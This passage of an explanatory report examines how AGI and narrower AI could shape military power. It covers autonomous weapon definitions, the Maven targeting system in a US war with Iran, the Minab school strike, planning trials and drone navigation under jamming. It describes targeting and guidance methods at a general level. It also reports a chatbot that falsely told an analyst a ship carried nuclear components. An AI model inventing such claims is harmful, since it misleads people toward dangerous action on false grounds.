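# AGI-Controlled Drones and Weapons and the Military Power of States

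## From remote-controlled drones to weapons run by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. An armed force with AGI could use it to analyse intelligence, plan operations, steer drones and missiles, and help design new weapons. The AI in today's weapons is narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as recognising vehicles in video.

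Military drones began as remote-controlled aircraft. A pilot on the ground watched the video feed and made every decision. Engineers have since moved parts of the pilot's job into onboard software. According to Krishnan and Ting (2026), engineers who study how operators command drones, the operator did the thinking in 2014, with help from a few hand-written flight routines. By 2026, they write, a drone could carry a small AI model that accepts a goal in ordinary language and matches the words to objects in the camera image.

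### Disputed terms

People disagree about what counts as AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which includes a great deal of physical labour. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts nominated by some 30 governments, describes a system that equals people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which leaves out manual work. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) compares these definitions and adopts a cognitive one. The choice matters for an army because an AI that could do all the work of a brigade's planning staff might still be unable to refuel a vehicle or reload a launcher.

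According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey two decades ago found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the technical literature. Commercial interest adds to the confusion, because each leading laboratory, according to the same paper, now circulates a definition of AGI that fits its own plans. Some people think a kind of AGI has already arrived. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, who has compared the coding ability of its model Claude to that of the company's top engineers.

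*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) is the most concrete attempt to measure AGI. It compares AI models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. These scores predate the models of 2026, but the unevenness behind them is still instructive. The models did well on tasks that required knowledge and badly at storing long-term memories. A general who wanted an AI adviser would care less about its average score than about whether it was weak in the areas the job required.

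"Autonomous weapon" is easier to define, though no definition is generally accepted. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. This includes weapons with a human supervisor who can override them, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes. Because the definition depends on who picks the target, a weapon needs very little intelligence to meet it. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and attacks them by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably an autonomous weapon already. An AGI-controlled weapon would be as independent as the Harpy, with broader judgement than any autonomous weapon has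 had.

Military potential is the force a state could generate from its technology, industry, people and organisation, as distinct from the force it fields today. A state that built AGI would increase its military potential at once, but its fielded force only later, if at all. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of US-Chinese competition by the Washington think tank CNAS, makes this point about power in general. To turn AGI into power, a state would have to apply it to specific, valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. According to the study, this conversion could prove unworkable in some cases.

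### One strike, step by step

The kill chain is the military term for the steps of an attack, from finding a target to checking the result. Suppose a supply truck is parked under trees several kilometres behind the front, and the opposing side has reconnaissance drones and small attack drones.

First, a pilot steers a reconnaissance drone over the area and watches its video to find the truck. Software scans the same video and draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle. In Radio Svoboda's *Found It, Struck It, Already Without an Operator*, a Ukrainian serviceman told Martyshchenko that the software can mark a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not have noticed.

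Next someone has to identify it. The software attaches a label, such as "truck". An analyst then works out whether the truck is military, whose it is and whether civilians are near it, and compares the image with other reports. Battle-management software gathers those reports in one place. Ukraine's Delta is one such system. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) covers it among the main AI tools of the Ukrainian forces.

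Then a commander decides whether to attack, weighing the value of the truck against the cost of the drone, the danger to bystanders, the law, and the other targets waiting. Software can rank targets or suggest a weapon, but a person gives the order. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has promised that humans will "always make final decisions" on what to shoot, as quoted in TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026).

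During the strike, a pilot flies an attack drone towards the truck and marks the target on the screen. On many drones, software can then steer the last stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance. This helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) that AI now helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet completely replace the operator.

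Finally, another drone films the spot. Software can compare the pictures from before and after, and a person judges whether the truck is out of action or needs a second attack.

### How much control a person keeps

People who debate these weapons sort them by the role a human plays in their decisions. The table shows how the usual levels of human involvement apply to the truck, with the nearest category in the Pentagon's directive for each.

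| Degree of control | What happens to the truck | Nearest Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves the attack on this truck before it happens | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | The drone selects and attacks the truck while a person watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | The drone searches an area and attacks the truck with no human part after launch | Autonomous |

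Real weapons are hard to sort into these categories, partly because the same machine can belong to more than one. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security concludes from this case that autonomy depends on the user's choices as well as on the machine. An army could therefore change the degree of control quickly, by changing an order or a software setting, and an outside observer might not notice.

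The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is also unclear, because an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single target. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then attack individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

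At least one weapon is plausibly at the fully autonomous end of the scale. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia began using the V2U drone in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Earlier, a 2021 United Nations report described attacks in Libya by Turkish Kargu-2 drones that had no data link to their operators. Some analysts took this to mean the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer rejects that reading.

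American policy does not require a human in the loop, though it is often thought to. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons never uses the phrase. The directive set up a demanding senior review for new autonomous weapons but did not ban them. The 2023 version keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no agreed definition. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review the directive again.

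### Adviser, controller, designer

AGI could enter this picture in three roles, and they carry different risks and pay off at different speeds.

As an adviser to commanders and their staffs, AGI would read reports, draft plans, work out supplies and recommend targets, and officers would decide what to do with the advice. The nearest thing today is agentic AI, meaning systems built on language models that break a broad goal into subtasks, use software tools and adjust as they go. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, see uses for such agents in intelligence, planning, logistics and decision-making, but found that many real applications were still experimental in April 2026. David Petraeus, a retired US general and former director of the CIA, expects "agentic AI staff officers" by 2030. Such advice can be wrong, and an officer in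 a hurry may approve it without checking.

A controller would give orders to the weapons themselves. Petraeus has described a possible version in which autonomous sensors send what they collect to a central command system, which directs weapons with little or no human involvement. An AGI could run two hundred drones with or without having to ask a person before each attack. Rickli and Knappe distinguish autonomy, the power to act independently, from agency, the ability to reach goals adaptably in complicated surroundings with little supervision. The Harpy has autonomy but hardly any agency. An AGI controller would have a great deal of agency, and its owner would decide how much autonomy to allow it.

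An AGI that designs weapons would do most of its work before a war. It would read the research literature, propose designs, plan experiments and interpret the results, while people and factories did the building and testing. It would increase a state's military potential long before it changed anything at the front. AGI might also take on this role sooner than the others. Negele and colleagues note that a brilliant AI scientist could be easier to develop than an AI that reliably does ordinary office work, because science may offer an easier setting for training. If that is right, AI could help a state invent weapons while staff officers still had to correct its supply planning.

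### Where the model would run

A general model would probably run in a data centre or a headquarters, with smaller models on the weapons, mainly because of its size. To use a model, a computer has to hold its parameters, the numbers learned in training, in fast memory. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 50 gigabytes, which is still a heavy load for a small aircraft whose battery also has to power its motors. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 20 gigabytes, or 5 after the same compression, which a compact onboard computer can manage. Smaller models can also run on cheaper computers, which matters for drones that are meant to be lost.

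The company Scout AI has built a system on this pattern. In a test described by TechSpot, a person typed in a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. It assigned parts of the mission to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones, and those models issued commands to the driving and flight software. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed truck. No person intervened after the initial command. The company ran this demonstration against a target that could not hide, jam or shoot back, so it is evidence that the division of labour works, but not that it would work in battle.

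The same division matters for the promises that AI companies make. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks through the cloud only. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need "edge deployment", which means running the model on the device itself. Cloud-only supply keeps a large model off the drone, but by itself it would not stop the model from directing drones over a radio link, as Scout AI's model did. OpenAI also relies on other safeguards, including its own monitoring software, cleared staff, and a contract term against independently directing autonomous weapons. That term applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so its scope depends on the directive.

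Splitting the work also has a military drawback. If jamming cuts the link, the drone can rely only on its small model, however capable the large one at headquarters is. AGI could therefore improve the plan and the choice of targets more easily than the last minute of flight.

### The position in December 2026

Language models already help military staffs, most visibly in the American war with Iran. Narrow AI steers many drones during their final approach, and both Russia and Ukraine use it (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, has warned that AI could take the lead in battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

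No public evidence shows that any armed force has given a general AI system control of its weapons, but secrecy limits what one can infer from that. Just Security found no reports of American forces deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that they do not. In February 2026 Anthropic, a supplier then in dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models, said that frontier AI was "not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

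The United States is still building the organisation that would use large numbers of autonomous machines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Planners aim for a first working capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A related programme is developing software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that companies' entries have been under evaluation since a contest opened in January, and that the results have not been published.

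All of this could be the start of a long series of improvements to familiar weapons, in which drones hit more often, staffs plan faster and each operator handles more machines. Some strategists expect a bigger change. In the research that Negele and colleagues review, advanced AI makes it easier to use so many autonomous machines that quantity beats quality, and so many decoys that an enemy cannot find the real force. Such a force could defeat an army with better weapons of the old kind, a possibility that leads easily to the claim that AGI would put its owner a military generation ahead. The question is whether AGI would mainly improve the weapons that states already have or change what kind of force can win.

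## Automating intelligence analysis and battle planning

The American military has gone further in using AI for staff work than for controlling weapons. Most of the systems it uses help people sort data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, as Steckler (2026) found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Such systems were used on an unprecedented scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That war is therefore the best evidence so far on whether faster analysis and planning change the result of a war.

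### From raw data to a plan

An intelligence staff receives far more satellite photographs, radar tracks, intercepted signals, drone video and written reports than it can read. If it is looking for mobile missile launchers, a radar may place a vehicle within a few metres without showing what kind it is. An intercepted radio message may name the unit but place it only somewhere in a valley, and an informant's report may be a day old. Software puts all of this on one map and one timeline, then estimates whether the pieces describe one launcher or several. It can only merge data it can access, and Steckler reports that in 2024 the manager of a US Army AI project complained that the Army's data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place".

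A computer vision model, trained on thousands of labelled pictures to recognise launchers, then searches the imagery and gives each object it marks a confidence score. Even a good model produces many false alarms when the object it is trained to find is rare. If a region contains 20 launchers and 100,000 other vehicles, a model that detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly marks one in a thousand of the other vehicles will mark 18 launchers and 100 other vehicles. An analyst who trusted every mark would be wrong about five times out of six.

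The staff next has to decide which objects matter most. Ranking software can combine a target's value, the time before it is likely to move and the certainty of the identification, but officers choose how much each factor counts. The staff then needs a course of action, an outline plan of which units go where, in what order and for what purpose. Human staffs usually write two or three and compare them.

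Assigning weapons to targets is a more mathematical task. Each aircraft or missile has some chance of destroying each target, and optimisation software searches for the most effective way to match the available weapons to targets. After the attack, the damage assessment goes back into the pool of reports.

| Step | Narrow AI and ordinary software | Language models | What AGI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
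| Merging reports | Match tracks and signals by time and place | Read and summarise written reports | Trace conflicting reports to their origins and judge which to trust |
| Detecting objects | Mark vehicles and buildings in imagery | Answer questions about what the detector found | Work out the purpose of an unfamiliar object |
| Ranking targets | Score targets by criteria that officers choose | Assemble the file on each target | Ask whether destroying a target would serve the aim of the war |
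| Drafting courses of action | Simulate the moves of both sides | Write outline plans from a mission order and a map | Anticipate how the opponent would respond |
| Assigning weapons | Solve the matching problem | Turn an officer's request into a query | Hold weapons back for needs that have not yet appeared |
| Assessing results | Compare images from before and after | Summarise damage reports | Change the plan when the results differ from the forecast |

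### Maven in the war with Iran

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon began the underlying project in 2017, largely to analyze drone video with computer vision. Google was its first technology partner and left in 2018 after protests about its involvement. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then took over, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. The software supported almost all American strikes on Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus that draws on Reuters.

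Language models were added to Maven late. Steckler cites figures from an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that separate their effect from that of computer vision. Before Maven, staffs could process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000 by streamlining the operators' work. Claude made this large difference without finding anything in an image, because so much of targeting consists of reading, sorting and writing. The figures cover only output and do not measure accuracy.

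American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. They averaged about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven's users could have processed the whole campaign's targets in less than three days. Preparing targets probably no longer limited the campaign. The supply of aircraft and munitions and the time people needed to check targets were more likely limits.

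Maven merged the intelligence, identified possible targets and ranked them by priority. People decided which candidate sites to feed into it, how heavy the opening attack should be and which of the recommended targets to strike. Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Some of this speed protected American crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said threat warnings now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Errors matter less in this use of AI, because a pilot who turns away after a false warning loses little.

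Besides Claude, the government used Elon Musk's Grok to enable strikes on Iran, as it disclosed in a lawsuit over a data centre owned by Musk's company (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without affecting operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir has an interest in presenting the models inside its product as interchangeable. If Sankar is right, though, most of the military value came from the data and the platform, and a rival with a slightly weaker model might be at little disadvantage.

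Speeding up one step can save no more time than that step took. Suppose a target takes two hours to prepare, one hour to review and one hour to reach by aircraft. Software that cuts preparation to one minute makes that step 120 times as fast, but the total falls only from four hours to about two. Half of the remaining time is human review, which a commander in a hurry can shorten much more easily than the flight.

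### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of the Iranian military. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence put up some time between 2013 and 2016 separated the school from the base, and that satellite images showed a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

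The most detailed account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation, which Torpey (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Its sources were officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Nobody from the teams responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the target before the launch, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one.

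The accounts differ over the part that AI played. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that some users relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why they thought it would. By contrast, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one system and the users in question were looking at another, but the published evidence does not show whether this happened.

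Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data. This defence is consistent with Bloomberg's account, since the software could have worked as designed while its users expected it to do more.

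Claude's role is even less certain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web. A supplier that cannot find out how a customer used its model in an attack can hardly correct the model afterwards. Former CIA director David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision in Minab, EconoTimes reported in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

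Others doubt that AI explains the strike. Wes Bryant, until 2025 a senior targeting adviser at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting standards. He said that relying on outdated imagery was common and that the first picture a targeter receives is only the start of the work. On this view, the same attack could have happened without Maven. The software is still part of the explanation, because staff could hardly have prepared more than 1,000 targets in a day without AI, and that pace left less time for extra checks.

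The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March. By September it had been nearly complete for months, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November. Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump initially blamed Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

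### How wrong targets get through

When a staff processes targets faster, it also passes on more errors from existing records. If one record in a hundred is out of date, a staff that handles 100 targets a day passes on one bad target, and a staff that handles 5,000 passes on 50. Each analyst may still see no more mistakes than before. The only remedies are to correct the records in advance or to have people check more of them. Spending half an hour on each of 5,000 targets a day would take more than 300 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

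The analysts who do check may be too ready to agree. People tend to accept a machine's answer even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, with a suggestion from an AI or from a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public and their choices had no military consequences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a headquarters. But the pattern suggests that an army that gives thousands of officers a new AI tool and a short course could lead them to trust it too much.

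Language models add another kind of error, because they can produce false information that was in no database. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which cites CNN. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons to Iran. The analyst's intelligence report nearly led American forces to intercept and board the ship, Schuler (2026) wrote in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Unlike in Minab, the input may have been correct, in which case cleaner records would not have helped, and someone would have had to check the chatbot's answer against the manifest to find the error.

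Even a correct detection can mislead a commander. In 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's computer vision detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor cited by Shabibi, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home, and two of them died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If the survivor is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander also needed to know whether the men inside were fighters.

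Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's models in December 2017, and found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the models were introduced, but this is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven and the campaign may have changed in other ways. The rise does count against the assumption that better detection automatically protects civilians.

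AI can also help find errors. After Minab, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its own use of AI to verify intelligence. How much these checks help depends on the sources they use. Checking a target against the same database will confirm the same mistake, but recent satellite images or a public map might reveal a school.

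Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks a decision afterwards, whoever made it. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so they do not get them.

### Plans drafted by machines

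Besides choosing targets, military planners have to decide how a force should move, what it should attack first and what it should keep in reserve. Several experiments have tested whether AI can make these decisions, and so far it seems to do best on small problems with clear scoring.

In 2024, two US Army researchers, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich, described an experimental system called COA-GPT. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 models military doctrine, a mission and a map, and asked for courses of action. The models produced the first drafts in seconds, and a commander could then comment on a draft in ordinary language and receive a revised one. The researchers tested the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II adapted to resemble a military operation. COA-GPT scored higher than programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by playing the scenario repeatedly, but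 its forces suffered more casualties.

The casualties show how much the result depends on the scoring. A plan that takes a bridge but loses half a battalion can get the highest score, and a commander might still reject it. The comparison was also only with other software. It showed that a general language model without special training could beat programs built for the task, which was a striking result in 2024, but not that it could beat a trained human staff. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, uses COA-GPT as his case study in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. He accepts that such systems can produce more options faster, but worries that commanders will rely too much on numbers, because morale, leadership and surprise matter a great deal in battle and are hard to score.

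The US Air Force compared software with human battle managers in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers in Nevada and software supplied by companies worked through simulated tactical problems, such as choosing which aircraft or weapon to use against a target. In the second round, in 2025, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated about 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the programme, cautioned afterwards that not all of the software's options were viable.

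A later round addressed that objection. The Air Force reported that the best software was up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods and that 97 per cent of its solutions were viable and tactically valid. Human solutions typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent met the standard. These results are impressive, but they somewhat overstate the software's advantage, because the Air Force compared the best software with people in general, and its own battle-management programme was reporting on technology it wanted to adopt. The problems were also narrow. They involved pairing weapons with targets, which is the part of planning where a judge can most easily tell a right answer from a wrong one.

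Larger-scale war plans have no such answer key. Scale AI executives Dan Tadross and Jared Jonker argue that these plans need AI all the more, because the Pentagon spends two years writing each operational plan, which is often out of date when it comes off the press. They make this case in a company report, covered by The Washington Times (2026), on "agentic warfare", the use of groups of AI agents to monitor a battle, plan and act. Scale AI sells such systems, but its complaint about slow plans is plausible, and so is its admission that language models have mostly helped junior staff to summarise emails and draft memos.

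Pruet, Makanju and colleagues give a reason for the gap between small problems and large ones in *AI and International Security* (OpenAI, 2026). They argue that deep learning can solve any challenge where success can be measured, given enough data and computing power. Progress has therefore been fastest in fields with clear right answers, such as mathematics. Success is easier to measure in a simulated air battle, which has a score, than in a campaign, which has one result, years later, whose causes historians still dispute. The paper lists as an open question what would make AI better than people at devising strategy.

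### What AGI would add to a staff

The ability to judge conflicting evidence would have mattered most in Minab. Knowing how far reports depend on each other is usually harder than reading them. Suppose that, from experience, a site has a one-in-ten chance of hiding a launcher. A source that detects 90 per cent of real launchers, but also reports launchers at 5 per cent of empty sites, now reports one there. The chance rises to 67 per cent. A second report of the same quality raises it to 97 per cent if it is independent, but if it only repeats the first, the chance stays at 67 per cent. An AGI that could trace every report to its origin, across millions of documents, would mistake repetition for confirmation less often than a tired staff.

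With the right access, an AGI system would probably have noticed that the analyst's note from 2019 and the school's website contradicted the military database. A clerk with a web browser and ten minutes would probably have noticed too. The contradiction was missed in Minab because two computer systems were not connected and nobody had time to look. AGI would have helped only if its owners had connected the systems and let any contradiction it found delay the strike.

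Anticipating an opponent is harder. Gallitelli draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, who held that nobody can predict the effects of an action with certainty because the enemy responds to it. Pruet and colleagues note that AI models have recently become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. But most of those events did not involve someone trying to defeat the forecast. An enemy who knows that AI is being used to analyze his movements has a strong incentive to stage false ones. According to Steckler, China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. An AGI might see through more of these tricks than narrow AI can, but an enemy that also had AGI would use it to design them.

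AGI would have its clearest advantage over today's staffs in replanning during an operation. When a bridge falls or a ship sinks, hundreds of arrangements that depended on it have to change, from fuel deliveries to the timing of air cover. A human staff needs hours or days to work through them. An AGI could keep the complete plan up to date and explain each change to the officers it affected. The units would still limit how often the plan could change. A supply column that has driven all night towards one town cannot follow a plan that sends it to a different one every ten minutes, however good each new plan is.

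None of this happens unless a military can absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared AI to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is "wired shut". He thought its military impact depended more on how well armed forces assimilate it than on the technology itself.

### Whether faster decisions win wars

A serious argument supports the claim that the faster side wins. If one force can find a target, decide and strike before the other reacts, the slower force is always responding to a situation that has already changed. American leaders emphasized this advantage in Iran. In March, less than two weeks into the war, Cooper said that AI helped commanders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react.

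The campaign achieved a great deal on the battlefield. It killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and Cooper later said that the United States had met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. But Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones during those weeks and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, according to *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). In June the regime was still in power and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) found that the war had achieved none of President Trump's stated goals. By late November Khamenei's son was leading the country, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the strait.

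Cooper and Turse can both be right. Cooper was speaking of the military damage, which AI had speeded up, and Turse of the political aims for which the United States had gone to war.

According to a Washington Post account cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list had been "mostly exhausted". A staff that can process thousands of targets a day can always report progress by counting what it has struck. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He said these systems do not address whether more strikes would bring strategic success.

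The United States made a similar mistake in Vietnam without any AI. Under Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, it measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and the figures did not measure the enemy's determination to go on. Gallitelli cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. Maven's counts may be more accurate, but the number of buildings destroyed is no better a measure of a government's will to resist than the number of enemy dead.

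AGI could in principle do better here, because it could advise on the aims as well as the targets. It might have warned before the war that bombing alone was unlikely to bring down the regime and that Iran would probably close the strait. Human experts could give that warning too. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) treats the war as one more failure of strategic air power, with or without AI. Political leaders who disregard such advice from people might also disregard it from an AGI, unless they had come to trust its forecasts more.

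The war with Iran is still only limited evidence of how much speed matters. The United States was far stronger, so nobody can say how much worse it would have done with slower staffs, and Iran needed only to survive. Against an equal opponent, the first hours could matter much more. Gallitelli cites the naval rule that a fleet must strike effectively first, because the ships it sinks cannot fire back. If two fleets find each other at the same moment, a faster staff could be enough for one of them to do so. The government that loses its fleet may not be able to build another before the war ends.

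## Guiding a single drone or missile to its target

Guidance is easier to judge than planning because a drone either hits its target or misses. Results from Ukraine so far suggest that small, cheap software has already greatly improved guidance, which would leave less for AGI to add.

### Finding the way without satellites

Most long-range weapons find their position using satellite navigation systems such as GPS. The signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a jammer can drown them out, and a false signal can lead a weapon off course. Ukrainian drones flying into Russia have to cross a strip of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide, according to Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025).

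Without satellites, a weapon can estimate its position from its own movements. Sensors measure every turn and change of speed, and software adds them up from the launch point, but the errors add up too. If the estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance flown, the drone is a kilometre off after 100 kilometres and is unlikely to find a particular building. A camera can slow the drift, because software can measure how far the ground has shifted from one picture to the next.

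The weapon can remove the error by comparing its camera image with a stored map. Before launch, its operators load satellite pictures and elevation data for the route. In flight, the software searches the camera image for features on the map, such as a road junction or a bend in a river, and calculates the drone's position from the angle at which they appear. Each good match corrects the estimated position. Ukrainian planners often give long-range drones routes with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, so a drone needs an accurate position throughout the flight.

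The method fails when the view differs too much from the map or contains nothing distinctive. Snow can cover a road, shelling can flatten a village, and the open sea looks much the same everywhere. Small drones also have difficulty navigating this way from higher up. Drones made by the American company Skydio could at first use camera navigation only below 30 metres, because the software found too few clear features above that height. Skydio raised the limit to 300 metres through ordinary engineering, by improving the software's geometry and using more of its own flight data, and did not need a more general kind of intelligence.

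Missiles navigated in this way long before cheap drones did. Early versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile compared the height of the ground beneath them with a stored elevation map, and near the target they compared camera images with stored pictures. They flew against Iraq in 1991 without GPS. Since then, machine learning has made image matching more reliable when the light or season changes, and small computers have become cheap enough to use once. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites.

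### Recognising the target and finishing the approach

Target recognition software first detects a patch of the image that might be of interest, then classifies it as a truck, a person or a building, and then tracks it from frame to frame. Tracking can work without classification. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone that Russia produces in large numbers, follows a moving object that stands out from its background, whether or not it is a military vehicle. The drone's designers preferred a simple, robust method to one that identifies objects, according to Bondar (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

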